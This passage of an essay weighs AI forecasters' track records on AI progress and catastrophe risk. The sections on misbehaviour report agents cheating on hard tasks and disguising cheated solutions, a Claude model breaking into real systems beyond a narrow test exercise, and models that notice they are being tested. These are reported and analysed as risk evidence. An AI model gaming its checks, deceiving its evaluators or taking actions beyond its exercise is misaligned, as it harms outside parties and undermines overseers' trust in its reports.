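The forecasters' lower accuracy on politics could mean that politics is harder for everybody to predict. How much weight a forecaster gets should depend on whether they still beat other people on those questions, and here they mostly seem to have shared the common view. The median respondent to AI Digest's 2025 survey also expected public concern to be about three times as high as it turned out, and Collier notes that in 2021 even relative sceptics of AI worried about propaganda. The forecasters apparently had little or no advantage on social questions, but did no worse than others. This fits the idea that skill at predicting technology carries over only weakly to predicting society. However, the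 evidence comes from fewer than ten political predictions, and they were not all independent, since Kokotajlo predicted propaganda and a divided internet as parts of one story.

In most of these political mistakes, the authors expected propagandists, voters and governments to respond to AI sooner than they did. If people who want to do harm are slow to adopt AI, some catastrophes are less likely than the authors thought, but if voters and governments are slow to notice it, society will be less prepared than the authors thought. We can't say whether the mistakes should raise or lower the authors' estimates of the chance of catastrophe without knowing which kind of slowness matters more.

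Few of the graders were outsiders. Kokotajlo assessed his own story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in conversation with Collier, the *AI 2027* team graded itself, and Alexander graded Cotra. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, also helped Epoch AI write up the 2025 survey. Todd, who ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. These graders report their own side's failures candidly, and many of the numbers are public, so biased grading is probably a smaller problem than the choice of which forecasts to grade. People reread *What 2026 Looks Like* because it turned out well. A fairer test would collect and grade every detailed story about 2026 published in 2021.

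### Right for the right reasons

Accurate forecasts of AI progress support the scaling hypothesis only if scaling caused the progress. In December 2026 Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, said that better algorithms have been the main source of the growth in AI's abilities in recent years. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement, adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, fewer than outsiders had assumed.

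Kaplan compared OpenAI's models by their loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and by a capability score that Anthropic built itself from many benchmarks. The comparison shows how far ability can now rise without better text prediction.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
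| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss, yet o1 and o3 were more capable. The difference came mainly from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever works. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to this method. Anyone who predicted fast progress in 2025 purely because companies would pretrain ever larger models was right partly for the wrong reason.

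Scale still matters because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In a model that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast.

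Many algorithms also become more valuable at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments comparing the transformer with the design it replaced. The transformer was about six times as efficient at 10^15 operations and about 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Extrapolating to the computing power used when the transformer first appeared gives about 91 times. That gain can't be divided between the algorithm and scale, because it depends on both.

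Better data also makes these records harder to judge. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made pretraining 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Believers in scaling had said data would matter, but they mostly meant more data rather than better data. Estimates of overall algorithmic progress also differ. The usual estimate is a threefold improvement a year, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for matching the abilities of an earlier model.

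The general idea behind the original scaling laws survived, but one of their most practical recommendations was wrong. They implied that with ten times the computing power, developers should make a model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* recounts that researchers corrected this only in 2022, with a recipe known as Chinchilla that increases both about equally.

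Kokotajlo has the best claim to have been right about the reasons for fast progress, because he expected the shift from larger models to models that work for longer. Aschenbrenner was about right on how much algorithms contributed, although he had more data than Cotra had in 2020. Cotra and Branwen were right that computing power would be essential, but Cotra greatly underestimated everything else. None of these explanations involves what goals an AI system would have or whether people could control it.

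### Believers in scaling who disagree about danger

The people who foresaw fast AI progress disagree widely about the danger. If foreseeing fast progress were a sign of understanding the danger, they should agree about it more than others do.

Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* in 2024 that there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which he co-wrote, urges an industry-wide pause because companies are not on track to align AI that can replace their researchers. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the scaling laws paper, has given a 25% chance of things going very badly. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2016 that AGI might need no fundamentally new ideas, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in *My views on "doom"* (2023).

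Others expected comparable progress and are much less worried. Aschenbrenner thinks controlling superhuman AI is an unsolved but solvable technical problem, although a very fast transition could easily go wrong. Ray Kurzweil, who used trends in computing power to predict human-level AI by 2029, recommended cautious optimism in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1% in *AI is easy to control* (2023), partly because developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network. They wrote the essay after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show that they foresaw ChatGPT.

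Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that methods which exploit growing computing power always outperform other methods in the end. In a 2023 talk, he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity instead of fearing it. Many people would call that outcome a catastrophe, so Sutton's disagreement with the pessimists is partly about values, which no record of predictions can settle.

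Even the companies that did most to prove scaling right disagree about which kind of scaling is dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can monitor and understand their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight while alignment is so uncertain. But he thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

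Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Optimists and pessimists would both have predicted that the larger model would be more capable, but they can interpret its lower score differently. An optimist can take it as a sign that stronger pretraining makes models easier to align. Kaplan notes that the largest model was also the most aware of being in a test, so a pessimist can respond that it may have behaved better for that reason.

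People who expected scaling to work disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both sides expected fast progress, so its arrival can't show which side is right about the danger. It is at most a reason to trust the group as a whole more and people who doubted scaling less.

The effect of giving more weight to people who expected scaling to work depends on who is counted in that group. Suppose the doubters all put the chance of AI catastrophe at 2%, while half of the believers say 40% and half say 2%, for an average of 21%. Raising the believers' share of the weight from 50% to 80% because of their better record raises the pooled estimate from 11.5% to 17.2%. If four fifths of the believers say 40% and the rest say 2%, the estimate at the 80% weight is 26.3%. The change in membership adds about nine points, compared with about six from the extra weight.

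Pessimists are probably overrepresented among the believers in scaling whose forecasts have been graded. People who fear AI have a reason to publish detailed warnings with dates, whereas believers who aren't afraid may prefer to start a company. Kokotajlo's example of early foresight is Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind. In a 2011 interview, Legg gave 2028 as his median date for human-level AI. He guessed that the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within about a year of reaching human level was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

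## The records of people who warned of catastrophe early

Legg expected human-level AI fairly soon and also feared it, but some of the best-known early warnings came from people who did not expect scaling to produce human-level AI. The main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the idea that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky took AGI seriously when most AI researchers ignored it, but he was largely wrong about how people would build it.

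In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team of programmers in a basement using a few deep insights to write an AI clever enough to rewrite its own code. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content" (roughly, data). Huge amounts of both have since been central to AI progress. Hanson didn't foresee today's neural networks either, and he praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts by hand that now looks like a dead end.

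Only some of the people who warned about AI also expected scaling to work. Kokotajlo did, but Yudkowsky did not. Sutton expected scaling to work and didn't fear the result. Anyone who gives extra weight to "the people who were right about AI" risks crediting Yudkowsky with forecasts that Branwen and Kokotajlo made.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel still took the danger seriously. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits,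 and he supported the growth of AI safety research, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

The table lists the predictions and arguments he criticised.

| Period | Yudkowsky's view | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010, and would probably cause extinction unless superintelligent AI came first | It did not arrive |
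| 2001 | His own small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not happen |
| 2008 | AI would advance suddenly, in one small project, without much computing power | Computing power has been essential, but a sudden advance is still possible |
| Early 2010s | The arguments for AI risk were close to decisive, and the chance of doom was around 50% | Unresolved, though Garfinkel saw large gaps in the arguments |
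| Mid-2010s | Theorems about rational choice show how advanced AI will behave | Disputed |

Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had not taken these misses into account. He concluded that Yudkowsky had a mixed record at best and tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction is one of the few forecasts of human extinction whose date has passed. The nanotechnology he expected never arrived, so nobody learned whether humanity would have survived it, just as nobody yet knows whether humanity would survive superintelligent AI. The failed forecast is evidence that he expected dramatic technologies too soon, but only indirect evidence about his judgement of what they would do.

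Part of Yudkowsky's 2008 view has also held up better than the rest. He expected AI to speed up its own development, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, gives that idea some support. However, this acceleration is happening over months in a company with enormous data centres, while Yudkowsky pictured it happening in a basement.

### Pioneers and selected failures

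Garfinkel acknowledged that he chose the examples because they were failures. He expected a full review to be more favorable to Yudkowsky, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the essay. He defended the selection by arguing that Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes.

A list of failures can show that someone is fallible, but not how often they fail. Suppose one person makes 50 predictions and gets 40 right, while another makes eight and gets four right. A critic can list ten failures by the first person and only four by the second, even though the first is right 80% of the time and the second 50%.

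Defenders also pointed out that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, and has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record, but people who understand an old mistake are less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes mostly concerns why he took so long to worry about AI, and doesn't explain why he had expected so much so soon.

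In comments on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made the more fundamental objection that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people without embarrassing misses have never made a big claim. Judging people by their misses rewards those who say little. Ngo considered Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and argued that people should defer to others mainly on which ideas to take seriously.

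Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but thought this was separate from whether Yudkowsky's probabilities were reliable. By 2022, few people in the effective altruism movement still doubted that AI risk was worth taking seriously. They disagreed about whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%, and being the first to think of an argument doesn't make someone especially good at judging that.

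Ngo also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. His solution was to correct for that first, and then give the corrected view a lot of weight. In one of his examples, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a research project and everyone else is 10% sure. Ngo halves the 90% and gives the result 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

That is only about twice the 10% we would get by ignoring Yudkowsky, and Ngo thought a factor of two would change few grant decisions.

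Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that some decisions depend on much larger differences in probability. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that could cause extinction matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value.

Shah's example assumes we adopt Yudkowsky's view outright, and pooling his estimate with others makes the difference far smaller. If we give 30% of the weight to a 99.99% estimate of AI catastrophe and 70% to a 10% estimate, humanity has a 63% chance of escaping it. Preventing pandemics then keeps 63% of its value, compared with 90% if we ignore the higher estimate. This result depends a good deal on the weight we give Yudkowsky and hardly on whether his estimate is 99% or 99.99%.

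Garfinkel is right about probabilities, and his two clearest examples are failed predictions of the same general kind as a forecast of imminent doom. Ngo is right that those failures shouldn't stop anyone from reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and that a fair comparison has to include the people who said nothing. Ngo's other evidence, that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over a decade, is weaker because Yudkowsky helped to persuade many of them, so their agreement is not fully independent of his opinion.

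### The olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky has made few numerical forecasts that anyone can score. One came from a discussion in November 2021 with Paul Christiano, who expected AI to advance more smoothly. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano invited him to give a higher figure, but he did not, so Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16%.

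AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. The likelihood ratio is 16% ÷ 8%, or 2. If the two men started with equal weights, the weighting rule gives:

- Yudkowsky: 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08) = two thirds
- Christiano: 0.08 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08) = one third

If AI had fallen short, Christiano's weight would have risen to 52% and Yudkowsky's would have dropped to 48%.

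Even this modest change in weight has a large effect if we apply it to forecasts of catastrophe. Christiano later put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. If we treat Yudkowsky's near-certainty as 99% and ignore the difference between takeover and extinction, the pooled estimate rises from 61% to 73%. With partial transfer (ρ = 0.3), it rises only to 64%.

Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won the bet, his views should get twice the weight. After a reader objected, Christiano agreed that this was unreasonable as a prescription and moved the remark to a footnote. Neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours, so the result was a poor test of the deeper theories behind their views. Christiano also pointed out that this area had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the bet couldn't show much about the value of extrapolating trends.

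Christiano expected the result to change his beliefs about AI more than his opinion of Yudkowsky. Before the outcome was known, he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. That is probably a better use of the evidence, because he can learn that AI is moving faster than he thought without adopting Yudkowsky's other beliefs.

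Other forecasts also make Yudkowsky's win less impressive. One reader gave gold a 30% chance when Christiano published the bet, which beat Yudkowsky's forecast by almost as much as Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's. Christiano also gave AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. The systems that reached gold in 2025 solved five of the six problems and failed on the hardest, so he did well on that question, for which Yudkowsky gave no number.

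### Yudkowsky's criticism of Bio Anchors

Yudkowsky also did better on timing than Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which put the arrival of transformative AI in the early 2050s. He criticised the report because he distrusted its comparisons with biology and expected a new approach to AI to make its calculations irrelevant. Similarly, nobody in 1900 could have worked out from existing machines when aeroplanes would become practical.

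Scott Alexander finds on Astral Codex Ten that no such break had come by early 2026. The biggest surprise was the 2024 speed-up in AI progress, but he doesn't think this was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind, because progress stayed smooth and measurable. Kaplan's later statement that better algorithms have driven most recent progress slightly supports Yudkowsky's view, but those algorithms run on the kind of large neural networks Cotra had assumed.

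Yudkowsky argued for earlier dates on the grounds that either the existing methods would pay off quickly or, if they were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. The existing methods did pay off quickly, so Astral Codex Ten calls his reasoning basically correct. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect.

An "either–or" argument is more likely to be right than either of its halves, but its success supports only the half that came true. Yudkowsky deserves credit for thinking that the 2050s were too late a date for AGI, but little for expecting a new approach, since Cotra described the actual route better than he did. AGI hasn't arrived yet, so his credit on dates is provisional.

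### Predictions about how AI would misbehave

The olympiad and Bio Anchors forecasts are about how fast AI improves. People who warned of catastrophe early also predicted how AI systems would behave, and those predictions are better evidence of how well they judge risk. Unlike a benchmark score, a model cheating or deceiving its testers is direct evidence about whether training gives AI the goals its developers intended.

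For example, suppose a pessimist gave an 80% chance that a model would do serious unauthorised harm in a test by 2026, and an optimist gave 40%. If a model then did so, the likelihood ratio would be 2, as in the olympiad bet. But if ρ is 0.6 for a question about behaviour and 0.3 for one about mathematics, the weight given to the pessimist on catastrophe should rise from 50% to 60%, compared with 55% after the olympiad.

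Much of the recent evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The table's figures from that study come from two automated summaries, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* and *Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

| Early expectation | Evidence from 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
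| AI will game whatever measure people reward it on | 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating | Observed |
| AI will deceive the people who check its work | An agent made a cheated solution look plausible | Observed in some cases |
| AI will cause harm while pursuing a narrow task | Models broke into real computer systems during security tests | Observed, but people disagree about what it means |
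| AI will seek power over long periods | METR saw no sign of this at the four companies | Not observed |
| AI will follow the letter of an instruction and ignore its intention | Language models usually do what the user meant | Mostly not observed, and people disagree about who predicted it |

The result in the first row doesn't favour the pessimists, because researchers who had no fear of catastrophe also knew that simple game-playing programs would exploit faulty scoring rules.

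The fourth row matters most to sceptics, who said in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration that AI systems actually seeking power would change their minds. So far they have had no reason to change them. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* accepts part of this, although its author is worried. The essay compares today's models with a stage in *AI 2027* where AI is misaligned "but not adversarially so". Today's models cut corners, but they don't appear to work out how their training rewards them and use that to score well in unfamiliar settings. The dangerous stage in *AI 2027* comes later, when AI knowingly works against its developers.

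### The security tests that reached real people

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a standard exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

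Mythos 5's behavior resembles a warning MIRI gave in 2017 about an imaginary superintelligent system that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people to experiment on. Mythos 5 was far less capable and did far less harm, but it also did things nobody had asked for in order to finish a narrow task.

Anthropic also found four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests by an outside company. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Optimists can reasonably say that a model which believes it is attacking a fake network has not shown bad intentions, though pessimists can answer that a safe model would have stopped when it saw signs the network was real.

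Anthropic has given both kinds of explanation. It told Congress that the incidents were best understood as resulting from the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

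Even the frequency of such behaviour depends on which tests one counts. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of the British runs, which came from a single exercise with the safeguards off. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That search missed a fourth incident, but a wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. These rates are low partly because the searches included many tests in which Claude had no working connection or no reason to attack anything.

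A bigger obstacle to scoring is that the early warners seldom gave dates or probabilities for their predictions. They mostly described superintelligent systems, so whoever scores them has to decide afterwards what they would have expected from a model like Mythos 5. The pessimist's 80% and the optimist's 40% in the example above are invented, and nobody can look up the real figures.

### The dispute over human values

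In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI assumed that an advanced AI system could work out what people intended, and warned that the system would still need to be built to care about those intentions. Critics often say that MIRI expected AI to be unable to understand human values and that ChatGPT proved it wrong, but MIRI made no such prediction.

Matthew Barnett makes a more careful criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argues that MIRI's researchers expected it to be hard to write down or extract a usable description of what people value, at least as good as an average person's judgement, and also hard to make an AI pursue it. Barnett thinks GPT-4 went a long way towards solving the first problem, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good or bad and usually get a sensible answer. It also generally does what users mean rather than what they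 literally say.

He has good textual evidence. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that the instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. A year earlier, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

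MIRI's researchers replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values. In their view, a model's good answers to moral questions show what it knows, but little about what it would do with far more power. Others added that small errors in a description of human values could matter much more once a very capable system was trying hard to satisfy that description.

The old texts support both readings. MIRI's researchers did treat describing human values as a serious difficulty, and language models have made it look easier. Rob Bensinger of MIRI concedes that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approvingly quoted the remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", but AI now understands English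 sentences very well and doesn't control the Earth.

How far this should lower a pessimist's estimate depends on how much of the difficulty they assigned to each problem. Suppose someone thought humanity had to solve both problems and had a 20% chance of solving each. If the two are independent, the chance of success is 4%. If language models have completely solved the problem of description, the chance of success rises to 20%, and the chance of failure falls from 96% to 80%. But someone who had always given description a 95% chance would barely change their estimate. Barnett thinks MIRI's researchers should regard alignment as easier than they once did, but they deny having expected much of the difficulty to come from the part that turned out to be easy. Without a record of the probabilities they assigned at the time, nobody can settle how much they should change their minds.

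Barnett wrote a year later that careless wording had led many readers to misunderstand the essay. He restated its target as the belief, common around 2015, that people would give an AI a fixed goal and it would pursue a subtle mistake in that goal to a disastrous extreme. Today's language models seldom fail this way when they follow instructions. The cheating that METR found is closer to the old fear, because a model satisfied a test without doing what the test was meant to measure.

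### Low risk from limited capability

The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence for optimism, though optimists sometimes cite it. Anthropic's assessments of its own models show why. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

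Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults should do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that this could be wrong if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or if their abilities and inclinations change suddenly as they grow.

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left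 out of the public version of its report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Since the company had an interest in a favourable verdict, the criticisms are probably more trustworthy than they would be if Anthropic had written them about a competitor.

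If today's models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a disaster, both optimists and pessimists should have expected them to be safe. The lack of a disaster doesn't show that alignment training works or that the pessimists are right about what more capable models would do.

Limited capability may not keep the risk low for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Optimists and pessimists will make different predictions about models that could do serious harm if they tried. If such models still behave well when they have a real chance to escape control and believe nobody is watching, people who expected alignment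 to be manageable should be trusted more on catastrophe. People who warned early should be trusted more if the models get better at hiding their cheating or start acquiring resources that nobody gave them.

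## Whether people who doubted fast progress should lose credibility on risk

Many people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely also expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. That mistake is a reason to trust their next forecasts of AI's abilities less. Whether it counts against their estimates of catastrophe depends on the reasons behind those estimates. Sceptics who thought AI was safe because it would never become very capable have lost that reason, but those who thought people could control very capable AI may still be right.

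The table shows two imaginary sceptics who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and think one could happen only if someone builds AGI.

| | Chance of AGI | Chance of catastrophe if AGI is built | Overall estimate | Overall estimate if AGI becomes 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts AGI will come | 5% | 20% | 1% | 18% |
| Thinks AGI will be safe | 80% | 1.25% | 1% | 1.1% |

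The same news should raise one estimate eighteenfold and barely change the other. So a sceptic's credibility on risk should depend on whether their low estimate relied on the forecast that failed.

A risk estimate can also depend on when AGI arrives, if it assumes decades of safety research beforehand. The best evidence of whether it does is what the person said before their forecast failed. Some experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute separate risk estimates for slow and rapid progress, and the difference between the two shows how far to revise their estimates if progress is rapid.

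### Predictions that AI would stop improving

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted AI's progress several times and still doubts that AI will lead to catastrophe. Scott Alexander reviews his record in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). In 2022, Alexander and Pinker debated online with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed simple questions, such as how many trophies are on a table after you put down two and add one. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't.

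Marcus was right about the models he tested, but GPT-4 could answer the question. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said "I doubt it will improve exponentially". METR's time horizons have since grown roughly exponentially. Alexander traces Pinker's doubts to 2019, when GPT-2 was new. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he calls Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and had no reason to look for Pinker's successes. Still, the two failed predictions are clear enough.

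Pinker's case against catastrophe partly depends on the view behind those predictions. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He doesn't think intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing until it reaches omniscience. Alexander replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3. He adds that newer models tend to improve at many tasks together, and that nobody has a good argument that improvement should stop just below human level.

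Alexander has the stronger argument about forecasting progress. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because a very intelligent AI might still need months of laboratory work to develop a new weapon. That would limit how quickly it could do harm, however fast the models improve.

Pinker also questions whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, which he discusses in his interview in Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). This doubt would be just as reasonable if AI had improved twice as fast. He should therefore give up any reassurance he took from expecting AI to stall, but he can keep the reassurance he takes from this doubt.

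It is hard to say how much this should change Pinker's estimate, because he distrusts numerical estimates of the risk. Robbins (2026) reports in a satirical review, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, that Alexander puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 25–30% and that Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". The two agree on more than their tone suggests. Pinker concedes in the subtitle of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that AI's dangers are real, and Robbins notes that both men want regulation and neither wants a ban.

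### Zitron's record

Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster on the technology industry, has a worse record. Dan Luu, a programmer who grades other people's predictions, reviewed it in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). The first row of the table comes from simianwords, a commenter who collects Zitron's predictions, and the rest from Luu.

| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024: "no signs that the transformer-based architecture can do significantly more" | Companies released far more capable reasoning models |
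| November 2024: Meta is "kind of a dying company", and Google and Microsoft don't know how to grow | In the first half of 2026 revenue grew 30% at Meta, 23% at Google's parent company and 18% at Microsoft |
| Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot is so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired | Gemini reached 750 million |
| The coding company Cursor has no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion |
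| OpenAI will either collapse or raise a lot more money | It raised a lot more money |

Luu doesn't score the last prediction, although it came true, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. The weighting rule supports that choice, because if Zitron and everybody else were 99.9% sure, the likelihood ratio is 1 and he gains nothing.

Some of Zitron's mistakes were about the present. In December 2024 he said AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he said models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". He later admitted limited improvement. Luu also finds his reasoning poor, which matters because someone can reason well and still be wrong. For example, the journalist Timothy B. Lee found that Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue left out the first ten days of February and counted ten days in March twice.

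Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, and then read the posts. This is fairer than collecting famous failures, but ChatGPT may still have favoured predictions that people had mocked. Luu expects the review to contain errors and has already corrected one about which OpenAI model Zitron meant. But Luu had earlier graded well-known futurists and found most of their predictions wrong too, so Luu is not a partisan for AI.

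Zitron's failed predictions matter for risk mainly because other people rely on his claims. Anyone who dismissed AI catastrophe because Zitron said the technology couldn't improve now needs another reason. His financial predictions matter much less. Luu points out that people could keep using today's models even if OpenAI and Anthropic both went bankrupt.

This also limits what a stock market crash could prove. In late 2025 the sceptical essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* asked effective altruists to rethink their belief in imminent AGI once investors lost confidence. A crash would be evidence that companies had overestimated their profits, and it could slow AI by making computing power harder to pay for. But it would be only indirect evidence about what AI can do, and weaker still about whether people can control it.

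### Forecasts of slow economic and social change

Some sceptics accept that AI will improve but expect it to change the economy slowly. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the easiest to grade because he has published dates and reviewed them himself. Erdil and Barnett discussed Erdil's forecasts from November 2023 in a podcast for Epoch AI. He thought he had been too pessimistic about mathematics by about a factor of two. He had also expected the leading AI companies to need about ten years to reach revenues of $30 billion or $100 billion a year. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI passed $30 billion by the end of 2025.

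In 2023, Erdil's median for AI that could do any remote job was 40 years away, or about 2063. By the time of the podcast, it was 30 years away. His median for full automation is now 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The questions weren't worded identically, but full automation is at least as ambitious, and he now expects it more than twenty years sooner.

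Matthew Barnett asked Erdil whether a forecaster who keeps moving in the same direction should "update all the way". Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to infer a bias. That was reasonable, since an unbiased forecaster who is equally likely to move either way will still make two revisions in the same direction half the time. But if Erdil's date keeps getting earlier, he will have to consider whether he reacts too slowly to evidence.

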